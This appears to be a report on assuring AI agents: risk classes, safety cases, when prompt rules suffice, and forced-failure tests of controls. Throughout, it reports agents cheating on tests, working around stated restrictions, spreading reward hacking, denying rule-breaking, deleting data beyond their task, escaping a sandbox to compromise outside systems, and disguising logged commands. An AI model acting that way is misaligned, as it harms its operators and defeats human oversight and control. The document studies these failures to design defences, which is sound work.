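Ranking by autonomy puts the folder cleaner at the top and the record reader near the bottom, which is the wrong order for preventing serious harm. The profiles address part of this problem. They treat the actions of a fully autonomous read-only agent as less risky than those of an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. A separate entry for data sensitivity can raise the read-only agent's risk, but the profiles don't cover leaks through security flaws. The tiers in Syed and colleagues are inconsistent because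 their examples are kinds of work, and the same kind of work can have very different consequences. Their low tier also takes human review into account, a safeguard that an inherent rating would ignore.

Consequence should therefore determine how much evidence an agent needs. Autonomy helps decide what to test. An agent that acts only with approval needs evidence about the approver, while an unattended agent needs evidence about its automatic limits. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) makes a similar split by recording an agent's level of agency without using it to calculate the risk tier. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) instead uses a consequence score to decide how much autonomy an infrastructure agent may have. This is sensible, but the score is a weighted sum of five factors, so low scores on four factors can hide a high score on the fifth.

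### Minimum evidence for sixteen cases

The table below combines these schemes. No standard contains it, and nobody has tested it. Each class also needs the kinds of evidence listed for lower classes. An irreversible class 2 harm, such as showing one customer another's account, should get class 3 evidence, in line with Srivastava's definition of high consequence.

| Class | Files | Credentials | Payments | Infrastructure | Tester; approver; longest approval |
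|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | Files that a script can recreate: the builders run the script | Token for an empty test project: the builders list everything it permits | Prepaid card holding $50: the card's terms rule out an overdraft | Isolated test server: the builders try to reach other systems from it and fail | Builders; team lead; one year |
| 2 (moderate) | Work that staff could redo in a few days: a trial restore, and failed attempts to write elsewhere | Token for internal support tickets: failed attempts to use it on other services | Refunds from an account holding $2,000: failed attempts to overdraw it or top it up | Internal reporting service: a trial restart and rollback on a copy | A separate team; the manager who would bear the loss; one year |
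| 3 (high) | A firm's only design files: a restore from a new backup that the agent cannot reach | Token that reads customer records: failed attempts, under live settings, to read the wrong record or send one out | Supplier payments large enough to halt the business: the server refuses forbidden payments and accepts approved ones | Customer-facing service: a rollback under realistic load, and failed attempts to skip approval | An internal group with its own reporting line; someone outside the business and testing teams; 180 days |
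| 4 (severe) | A hospital's only treatment records: a full recovery drill in which staff work without them | Administrator key: outside testers try to destroy systems and backups together, and fail | Open transfers from the main account: each of two barriers stops a forbidden transfer with the other switched off | Control system of a chemical plant: a separate safety function that meets its SIL and that the agent cannot alter | An outside party; a senior executive, on the basis of a safety case; 90 days |

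In class 1, the builders can check their own work because a mistake in the check would do little harm. Their main task is to confirm that the case belongs in class 1, for instance by checking that nobody keeps a live key on the test server.

In class 2, the organisation expects to repair the damage, so it needs to know that the repair works. A separate team should test it because builders tend to test the failures they designed for. This takes perhaps an afternoon of a colleague's time. The manager who would bear the loss approves the access, since a team lead may be willing to risk another department's budget.

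The required evidence should increase most between classes 2 and 3, as it does between levels D and C in DO-178C. Class 3 losses are often permanent and often fall on customers who had no say in the decision, so the organisation can't count on learning from its first failure. The tests have to use live settings because a wrong permission may exist only there. The testers need a separate reporting line because they might otherwise report to the person who promised the launch date.

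Extra evidence from a single team adds less than it seems to. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites earlier work on why diverse evidence need not provide independent support. If one team uses the same list of payment methods to write a spending limit, the tests for it and the monitor for it, all three will miss any method not on the list.

In class 4, the victims can't recover, so preventing the harm shouldn't depend on a single control. A second control helps only if it doesn't fail along with the first. Suppose one control fails in 10% of attempts and another in 20%. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of attempts. If they share a cause, such as the same stolen password, the figure could be as high as 10%, and the second control would add nothing. Srivastava requires evaluators to use the whole range, from 0% to 10%, unless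 they have evidence of independence. Testing each control with the other switched off shows whether each works alone, but reviewers still have to look for shared passwords, code and suppliers.

The 90-day limit for class 4 is stricter than Srivastava's default for well-tested controls. The example profile for a coding agent is stricter still, lasting one month or until a material change. A senior executive should approve class 4 access because few other people can accept a risk to the whole company. However, even a chief executive can't accept the risk of injury on behalf of a plant's workers.

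Even this evidence can't justify class 4 access when only the agent's own judgement prevents the harm.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, based on evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case is useful at class 4 because somebody has to explain why the tests are sufficient.

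For the payment agent, the main claim might be that the agent cannot empty the company's account. That follows only if several smaller claims are true:

- every payment the agent can start goes through the payment server
- the server refuses payments above $10,000 without approval
- the agent cannot give that approval
- the agent cannot change the server's settings
- payments below the limit cannot add up to a ruinous amount

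A team could have hundreds of successful tests for the second claim and never consider the fifth. Without a daily cap, 1,000 payments of $9,999 would total almost $10 million. Setting out the argument helps a reviewer notice the gap. The reviewer can also challenge the first claim by looking for another route, such as a payroll file that the bank processes overnight.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is the clearest account of such a challenge. Six people spent about a day a week for three months examining a public safety case from Google DeepMind. The company had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It claimed that doing so would require both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, roughly the model's knowledge of its own circumstances, and that the model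 lacked at least one of them.

The reviewers praised the argument's clarity but found that it never defined severe harm. It also left unclear whether the "model" included its tools and memory, and whether "internal deployment" could extend to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents happened without concealment, through privileged access and the failure of ordinary controls, as the PocketOS deletion did on a much smaller scale.

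Feakins and colleagues object that many safety cases for advanced AI only justify a release after the fact. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes during testing is only part of the safety case. The case for the payment agent should therefore explain why the team gave it the main account when a separate account with a small balance might have been enough.

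Agents also change faster than the systems for which engineers developed safety cases. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends tracking delegated authority, changed assumptions, remaining unknowns and events that would invalidate the argument. For example, a new tool that can start payments would undermine the first claim above, even if every old test still passed.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. A company with a payment server has an easier task, because most of its safety case concerns ordinary software and permissions.

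### Objections to grading evidence this way

The levels are partly arbitrary. Nobody has shown that 180 days is better than 150, and Srivastava calls the intervals illustrative defaults. An organisation can calculate some thresholds, as with the payment limit, but people still have to choose the tolerable loss. An arbitrary threshold can still be useful if the organisation sets it before seeing the results, because a team that has just missed a threshold will find reasons why it was too strict.

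A more serious worry is that paperwork will replace safety. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues accept that a badly done safety case can become a rubber stamp. They also report the AI researcher Greenblatt's argument that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Srivastava concedes that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that writing a requirement into a profile doesn't guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it.

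A review process that never changes a decision is probably paperwork, and the best defence against that is to ask for evidence that could come out badly. For example, trying to delete a production volume with the agent's token can reveal that the agent has access it shouldn't have, which a signed policy can't do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* offers a good test of its own method, which is that institutions examining their live agents should find surprises, such as controls that exist only in documents or permissions broader than the policy.

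Heavy evidence requirements may also lead people to use unapproved agents. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. At an assumed $15,000 per person-month, that would cost $60,000, thirty times the most an agent could lose from a $2,000 refund account. According to the profiles, 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform, and no bank could review each of those agents at that length. If approval takes months, some employees will give their own password to a tool they found online. None of these schemes includes data on how often this happens.

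Checks for the low classes therefore have to be quick. A class 1 check should take minutes, and software can do much of it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes compiling Level 1 profiles largely automatically for agents on a shared platform. Outsiders would verify the platform's limits once, and the result would apply to every agent on it, though a flaw in the platform would then affect them all. The records can be small too. Khan and Kumar K S stored about five months of one developer's agent activity in 15 megabytes.

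It helps to control credentials as well as agents. An employee can't give an unapproved agent the administrator key if the key isn't on the employee's laptop. This protects the company even from agents it doesn't know about, which an approval form can't do.

The strongest objection is that no scheme has been shown to reduce harm. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses, including whether teams can complete the records at acceptable cost, and nobody has tested any of them. Syed and colleagues say their lifecycle has not been empirically validated. Sure's before-and-after scores come from invented scenarios. Khan and Kumar K S measured how often checks were missing but did not test whether their gates would help.

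An organisation should therefore treat any such table, including the one above, as a starting point. It can test for itself Srivastava's hypothesis that independent testers find failures the builders miss. Both groups would test the same controls without seeing each other's results, and the organisation would then compare the failures they found. If the independent group found nothing new across many class 2 agents, the organisation could reasonably drop the independent testing requirement for that class. It should be slower to relax the requirements for class 4, where a single missed failure could cost more than all the reviews together.

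## When instructions in the prompt are an adequate safeguard

Most of the evidence described so far concerns enforced controls, such as a server that blocks large payments. Companies also rely on instructions in the prompt, such as "ask before deleting anything" or "ignore instructions in e-mails". These take a minute to write and usually work. Whether they are an adequate safeguard depends on what happens when they fail.

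### How a written rule affects the output

A developer usually puts rules for an agent in the system prompt, which is text that the agent's program places before the user's request. The program sends the model this text along with the tool descriptions, the conversation and the results of earlier tool calls. The model calculates how likely each token (a word or part of one) is to come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. A rule against deleting files makes a delete command less likely, but nothing in this process checks the finished command against the rule and blocks it if they conflict.

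Training makes a model more likely to follow instructions in its prompt, because developers reward outputs that follow them. But whether the model follows a particular instruction still depends on the rest of the text. A rule that holds in a short conversation may fail in a long one, or when somebody words a request differently.

### How rules fail without an attacker

Some rules fail because their wording doesn't determine what the agent should do in a particular case. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of reusable files that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A rule like "delete only what nobody needs" would probably not have prevented this unless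 the agent had first found out which files other teams needed.

A rule can also drop out of the text the model reads. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so when a long task exceeds that limit, the agent's program has to cut or summarise something. A rule that is cut no longer has any effect. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), one interviewed builder described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents. The sub-agents exceeded their limits, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory, which holds the user's files. Developers can reduce this risk by repeating the rules in every request and every sub-agent's prompt.

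Pressure to finish the task is harder to remove. Developers train agents partly by rewarding completed work, and a rule that blocks completion conflicts with that training. Another builder described a production agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on broadcasting messages. That restriction seems to have been enforced in software, so the example also suggests that agents can get around enforced controls that have gaps.

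The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour when it tested models on cybersecurity tasks with stated limits. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside those limits or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The rates for the five models ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高*). AISI regards these as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

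The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives examples of how models responded to rules in their context. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised a rule but treated its own case as an exception. Repeating the rules more often would not obviously prevent this behaviour.

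Agents can become more likely to cheat when they see other agents do it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Vaid told the agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and gave them a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% did. The agents had no explicit rule against cheating, so these figures don't measure disobedience. Still, a company that tests one agent alone should not expect the result to hold for a team.

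### How much does adding a rule help?

The most direct test is *Every Model Cheats*, in which Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. One had no rule about cheating, another told the model to solve the task legitimately, and the strictest listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Reviewers audited all 1,518 runs.

The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with no rule to 8.5% with the strictest one. Few safeguards achieve that much with as little effort as adding a paragraph of text. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and the cheating that remained shifted towards a different kind. Four models cheated more when given a rule, though this may be chance. The total of 1,518 runs works out at one for each combination of 22 models, 23 tasks and 3 prompts, so each model's rate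 under a given prompt depends on only 23 runs.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026) report a much smaller benefit in *Position*, a paper arguing that people must be able to stop and constrain AI systems while they run. Their benchmark, ControlBench, has 900 tasks, each of which combines a goal with an explicit limit and a behaviour the agent should not complete. The tasks cover six kinds of risk, such as gaining lasting access to a system or evading a policy. Li and colleagues tested OpenClaw agents running on GPT-5.2 and counted a failure whenever the agent kept working towards the restricted goal.

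| Set-up | All tasks | Gathering information about internal systems | Keeping unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw alone | 63% | 93% | 75% |
| With public safety add-ons | 58% | 90% | 71% |
| With an automated system for selecting add-ons | 59% | 91% | 72% |

The safety add-ons prevented failure in about 45 more tasks out of 900. According to Li and colleagues, the agents often acknowledged a restriction, added some cautious language, and then continued by another route, as if the restriction were only a preference. Anyone who read only the replies would have overestimated how well the restrictions worked.

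The 63% should not be taken as a failure rate for office work, because Li and colleagues generated their candidate tasks with techniques for tricking models into unsafe behaviour and counted unsafe advice as well as unsafe actions. GPT-5.2 is also several generations old. The small difference between the rows is more informative than the 63% itself, because it suggests that giving more guidance to a model that is already ignoring a limit may not help much.

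Newer models can do far better. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online on 1 December 2026, reports how often agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Among 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

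The cheating rates don't represent ordinary use, because Gray Swan chose scenarios that give an agent an opportunity to cheat, and most working days contain fewer of these. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact place in the ranking means little. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

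Still, a nearly eighty-fold difference between models is too large to dismiss. The same sentence in a prompt may be a fairly good safeguard with one model and a poor one with another. A company that switches to a cheaper model might lose most of the protection even if it keeps the same prompt.

People who build agents mostly seem to agree that prompts are not enough for serious risks. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners from 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 others who had built software agents. The researchers' proposed practices included enforcing high-risk limits below the prompt layer, for example by restricting access or intercepting tool calls, and 80.8% of those surveyed rated this effective. The survey measured opinion, not how much harm such limits prevent, and 55 of the 80 respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for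 studies. One interviewee said that "we run with our eyes closed" for efficiency, although everyone knew the risks of going without safeguards.

### Attackers and the ranking of instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone is trying to make the rule fail. Developers try to prevent this by training models to rank instructions by source. Typically the system prompt comes first and the user second, while text from tools should be treated only as information. Training uses conversations in which these sources conflict and rewards outputs that follow the higher-ranked one. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company also uses to find weaknesses before release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already reached the top scores on commonly used robustness tests.

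The results are good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a system card, a document in which a developer publishes safety results for its models. 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reports these figures from it:

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness when instructions of different rank conflict | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| Robustness to instructions planted in outside content | 97.13% | 95.80% |
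| Runs in which the model got round a restriction, at maximum reasoning effort | 28% | 15.9% |

An agent based on GPT-6 Sol that read 100 planted instructions as difficult as those in the test would follow about three of them. Most agents will never encounter 100 such instructions, but an attacker who finds one that works can send it to every company with a similar agent. Low success rates also add up when people keep trying. In a contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with AISI, about 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, so participants broke the models' rules 62,000 times, counting repeats of the same attack.

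The bottom row of the table needs more caution. OpenAI notes that the test left out system-level controls. It also notes that models increasingly recognise test situations and sometimes mistake the obstacles in them for prompt injection. If models also make this mistake outside tests, a model that has learned to distrust instructions in tool results might disregard a genuine warning there.

Resisting attackers and obeying limits are therefore separate qualities, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate tests for them. Gray Swan's results also support the distinction. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection but cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A buyer who asks for only one of the two figures could choose an unsuitable model.

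Ranking instructions has limits that better training may reduce but can't remove. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, a model receives instructions, documents and tool results as a single stream of tokens. A language model has only a learned tendency to treat some text differently, whereas an operating system uses hardware to separate its core from ordinary programs.

Ranking also helps only when two instructions conflict. At PocketOS, as far as the public accounts show, the agent received no instruction to delete a volume, so it had nothing to rank lower. Even a perfect ranking can fail to stop false information. If a supplier's invoice gives the wrong total, it contains no instruction for the agent to reject, and the agent may pay the wrong amount while following every rule in its prompt.

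### The case for relying on prompts

Despite these numbers, prompt rules are better than other controls for many purposes, and sometimes they are the only option.

Compliance is improving quickly. GPT-6 Luna got round restrictions 15.9% of the time, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna exploited a misconfigured review system in 0.3% of cases, and their GPT-6 successors never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate in Gray Swan's scenarios is low enough that a company might reasonably rely on the prompt alone to enforce a minor rule.

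Many rules can't be written as code. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding which can. Software must be able to observe the relevant facts before the action, and the rule must be definite enough to leave little to judgement. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" meets these criteria because a program can look up the vendor on a list. "Supplier ranking should remain fair" doesn't, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review. Instructions about tone, political neutrality or when a customer sounds distressed enough to need a person don't meet the criteria either. A list of banned words would enforce them only crudely and would annoy users.

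A general instruction can also cover situations that no programmer anticipated. Nobody could have written a software limit for the gym's booking system without knowing about its flaw, but an instruction such as "don't do anything that affects other customers" might have stopped the agent from cancelling a stranger's place. It is unclear how well this works, and it is discouraging that cheating shifted to another kind under Kouremetis's strictest prompt. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in ordinary computing tasks, so that software can detect when an agent takes one, and varies how much the prompt reveals about them. A company could test its own general rules in the same way.

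Prompts can also lead an agent to the right action, whereas a hard limit only blocks the wrong one. Suppose an agent can't free up disk space without deleting a shared file. If software blocks the deletion, the task remains undone, and the agent may look for another way to delete the file. If the prompt instructs the agent to ask the storage team first, the space may be freed safely. Of Lyu and colleagues' respondents, 83.8% rated a similar kind of guidance effective: writing down recurring pitfalls and project conventions for agents to read. Slightly fewer gave that rating to enforcing high-risk limits outside the prompt.

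Li and colleagues acknowledge that enforced controls have drawbacks. The controls can block legitimate work, and somebody has to maintain them and decide who may override them. For a low-risk agent, that effort may be more trouble than the errors it would prevent.

### When a prompt alone is enough

Both sides of this argument are right about different rules, and the consequences of failure determine which rules. For a rule about a repeated task, the total damage is roughly:

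loss before anyone acts = tasks a day × days until someone notices × share of tasks in which the rule fails × loss per failure

For example, a support agent might answer 300 enquiries a day and be instructed in its prompt not to offer free delivery, which would cost the company $8 each time. If the agent breaks this rule in 1% of enquiries and someone notices after a day, the company loses 300 × 0.01 × $8 = $24. If it breaks the rule in every enquiry, the company loses $2,400 in a day, or $72,000 if nobody notices for 30 days.

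The failure rate is the hardest of these quantities to know. Published rates vary from 0.01% to 63% depending on the test, and a company's own rate can change without warning. One cause, which Lyu and colleagues call "change nothing, change everything", is that a provider updates the model and the agent behaves differently, although the team hasn't touched its code or prompt. An attacker can also raise the rate. The cautious approach is to assume that the rule fails every time, as if it had been deleted from the prompt, and ask whether the result would be acceptable.

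That gives a simple rule. A prompt alone is an adequate safeguard if the result of the model ignoring it would be tolerable, quickly noticed and reversible. It is easiest to see why all three matter by dropping each in turn:

- **Tolerable:** An agent rearranges a hospital's appointments against its instructions. Staff notice within an hour and restore the schedule, but a patient has already missed urgent treatment.
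- **Quickly noticed:** The free deliveries cost $8 each and the company could easily stop them, but nobody looks at the figures for a month.
- **Reversible:** An agent sends one customer's home address to another. The company learns of it within minutes and can't take the address back.

The last condition should apply only to harm that matters. Taken literally, it would rule out every e-mail, since nobody can make a recipient forget a curt reply. An apology is enough to repair a bad tone but not a leak. The person who would bear the harm should also have a say in what is tolerable. For the gym booking, that was the customer who lost a place.

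Noticing when an agent breaks its instructions can't depend on the agent, so someone has to be responsible for monitoring it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AISI asked the five models it tested whether they had broken the rules, most would not admit it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 25 incidents that involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 25 incidents.

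Many everyday failures would probably pass the first condition. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor and 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the complaints, and there is no count of successful sessions, so they don't show how often agents fail. They do suggest that severe cases are a minority worth separating from the rest.

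### Four uses of an agent

The next table applies the rule to four agents.

| Agent | Rule in its prompt | If the model always ignored it | Is the prompt enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser with no other tools | Report figures exactly and stay neutral | Staff would read wrong or slanted summaries | Yes, for routine reading |
| E-mail drafter that can't send | Be polite and promise nothing | Staff would have to rewrite the drafts | Yes, for tone and promises |
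| Refund agent with an account holding $2,000 | Refund only damaged goods | The company would lose up to $2,000 | Yes, for deciding who qualifies |
| Coding agent that can delete production data | Never delete a live volume | The company would lose its database | No |

The summariser is less safe than it looks, because people read summaries to avoid reading the original, and a wrong figure may go unnoticed for months. The company can fix this by having each summary link to the passages it draws on and asking someone to check a few summaries each week. If doctors use the summaries to choose doses, errors aren't tolerable and the prompt is no longer enough. Relying on the prompt also assumes that the agent can't send anything. If it gains web access, malicious instructions in a document might make it leak what it has read, so the company should rate it again.

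Instructions in the prompt are an adequate safeguard for the e-mail drafter because a person reads each message before sending it and the agent has no permission to send it. If the agent sent routine replies on its own, a rule about tone would still be adequate, since a rude message does limited harm and the recipient will probably complain. A rule against mentioning other customers' details would not be adequate, because a disclosure cannot be undone. The better safeguard is to let the agent read only the records of the customer it is writing to.

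In the refund case, the prompt can guide the agent's judgement about whether a photograph shows a damaged lamp. The $2,000 limit comes from the account, and an instruction in the prompt to spend no more than that would be a poor replacement. The limit works only if a person checks some refunds before adding more money. If the account refills automatically every day, a month of failures could cost $60,000.

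The production deletion fails at least two of the conditions, because the loss isn't tolerable and can be reversed only if a backup survives. Noticing it quickly doesn't help much when the deletion takes nine seconds. A tested 48-hour undo window could make the deletion tolerable, but then the window would be the safeguard. The company should still keep the sentence in the prompt because it makes attempts less frequent, and a credential that can't delete anything will block the rest.

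### Could a very low failure rate justify an exception?

Suppose a model breaks the deletion rule in only 0.01% of the situations that tempt it to, the same rate as GPT-6 Sol's failures in the instruction-ranking test. If the coding agent meets 120 such situations a year, the expected number of deletions is:

120 × 0.0001 = 0.012 a year, or about one in 83 years

That might be enough for a moderate loss. But a board that wanted to limit ruinous losses to one in 1,000 years would need a failure rate of about one in 120,000, which is too low for most companies to show in trials. An attacker would also look for a situation that the trials left out. Months of uneventful use are even weaker evidence than trials. O'Reilly's article calls the resulting confidence the normalisation of deviance, in which each day without an accident makes the next risky connection feel safer.

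The trust companies place in people who work under written instructions doesn't by itself justify trusting AI agents on the same terms. An experienced database administrator could delete everything, but companies also limit such people, for example by requiring two signatures for large payments. Copies of one model can also all fail on the same input, in many companies at once, whereas an administrator's mistake isn't repeated simultaneously elsewhere.

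Instructions in the prompt should therefore not count as an adequate safeguard against production deletions, since the company can remove the credential instead. The same applies to any class 4 action.

An exception is easier to defend when a rule can't be coded and people already do the job imperfectly. Suppose a hospital publishes case reports and must first remove anything that could identify a patient. Publishing a patient's identity can't be undone, so the prompt fails the test. But if staff miss one identifying detail in 1,000 and the agent misses one in 10,000 in a fair trial on the hospital's own documents, refusing to use the agent would expose more patients. The hospital could reasonably allow the agent for one fixed version of the model, with a written reason and an expiry date, as Srivastava requires for exceptions. It should also have a program search each report for the patient's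 name before publication, which would take little work and catch some of the worst mistakes.

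## Testing enforced limits and human approval

A program that searches case reports for patients' names is an enforced control, but it can still fail. It may miss a nickname, or somebody may have switched it off during an upgrade. An organisation that relies on a control needs evidence that it works. For most software controls, this evidence is easy to get because testing them doesn't require predicting what the model will do.

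### The claim behind each control

Controls act at different points between the model's output and the harm, and they support different claims. Each example claim below is worded so that a single observation could refute it.

| Control | Where it acts | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped, short-lived credential | The service that accepts it | The agent's token can edit web domains and nothing else, and expires after an hour | The service carries out a deletion sent with the token, or accepts the token after two hours |
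| Server-side check | The payment server | No payment above $10,000, or to an account off the supplier list, goes through without approval | One such payment reaches the bank |
| Sandbox | The operating system around the agent | Nothing the agent runs can read or change files outside | A program inside reads a marker file outside |
| Network limit | A firewall between the agent and the internet | The agent can reach only the listed sites | A request arrives at a test server that isn't on the list |
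| Reversible transaction | The system that makes the change | Staff can undo any deletion for 48 hours | A volume deleted 47 hours ago comes back incomplete |
| Separate backup | Storage under another account | Nothing the agent can do affects the backup, and staff can restore it within four hours | The agent's credentials can delete the backup, or a restore fails |
| Approval gate | Between the request and the action | The action waits until an authorised person approves exactly that action | The action runs without approval, after a refusal, or with details changed since the approval |

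A spending limit can prevent harm, while undo windows and backups only repair it afterward. They don't help against a leak. A short expiry on a credential limits how long a thief can use it, but this offers little protection when a deletion takes nine seconds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

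A control may also be missing even though everyone believes it is in place. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe three cybersecurity exercises in which Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access. A configuration error had left the machines online, and the agents broke into real systems at three organisations. Sending one request to an outside address before the exercise would have exposed the error.

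In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had escaped a test environment whose only permitted route out was Artifactory, a service that downloaded software packages. The agents exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the public internet, then used stolen credentials and other flaws to compromise Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testers who only sent a request straight to an outside address might well have seen it blocked and concluded that the network limit worked. Testers should therefore assume that an attacker controls each permitted route and find out what that attacker could reach.

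### Sending the bad call on purpose

A forced-failure test assumes that the model has already made the mistake. An engineer writes the harmful call, sends it to the control and records whether the harmful effect occurs. For the $10,000 payment limit, on a copy of the live system, the test might go like this:

1. Write down the claim and the result that would refute it.
2. From the agent's own machine, with its own credential, request a payment of $10,001 to a test account.
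3. Look for the payment in the test bank's records. An error message isn't enough, because a server can return one after the money has gone.
4. Try other forms of the same harm, such as two payments of $6,000 a second apart, or a payment to a supplier whose bank details the agent has just changed.
5. Overload the server that checks the limit, then crash it, and send the payment again each time.
6. Send an ordinary $500 payment, which should go through.
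7. Switch the check off and repeat the $10,001 payment. If it still fails, something else was blocking it, and the earlier refusals are no evidence that the check works.

The agent's own log is a poor substitute for the bank's records. Lu and Bengio report that OpenAI's agents developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale.

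Because no model takes part in the test, the result describes only the control. In the expected-loss formula, the test estimates P(harm, given failure), and P(failure) has to come from tests of the model. Testing the control directly also takes much less work. If an agent wrongly tries to delete a database once in 10,000 tasks, it would take about a million tasks to trigger the control 100 times, but an engineer could send 100 deletion requests in an hour. The result still applies if the model changes, provided the new model has the same credentials and routes.

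Scripted tests cover only the calls engineers have thought of, and a model that keeps trying, or an attacker, may find another that gets through. Once the limit has blocked the scripted calls, engineers can learn more by telling a capable agent to get around it on the test copy and watching what the agent tries.

To test controls that reduce harm without stopping it completely, Srivastava compares forced failures with the control on and off. In an invented example, harm follows 12 of 40 failures (30%) with the control off and 1 of 80 (1.25%) with it on, which suggests that the control removes 96% of the harm. But the samples are small, so at 95% confidence the rate could be as low as 16.6% without the control and as high as 6.8% with it. Srivastava reports the ratio of these two bounds, at which the control would leave 41% of the harm.

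### How many rules can software enforce?

Companies often write rules into a prompt when code could enforce them. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) checked whether ordinary code, which they call a symbolic guardrail, could enforce each written rule in three benchmarks. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules that applied to the agent's behaviour, or 74%.

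| Benchmark | Applicable rules | Enforceable in code |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench, in-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench, medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |

All but five of the 93 rules needed only simple measures. The most common was to check a tool call against the database, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The gym's booking system lacked such a check. Other rules needed a fixed confirmation question, fixed reply wording, or a filter that rejects output in the wrong form. The remaining five, all medical, needed code that controls the order of actions or tracks where information goes.

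The 74% is not a reliable estimate for other agents. AI models wrote the medical rules for the study, and without those rules the share is 59 of 69, or 86%. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks and found only seven with rules precise enough to check. Five of the seven had rules that covered more than a single task, and all five were for agents with a narrow job. Nobody has a comparable list of rules for a coding agent that can run any command.

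The researchers then ran agents with every rule in the prompt, first without the coded checks and then with them.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20%, with another 10% unclear | 68% | 70% |
| In-car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
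| Medical, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

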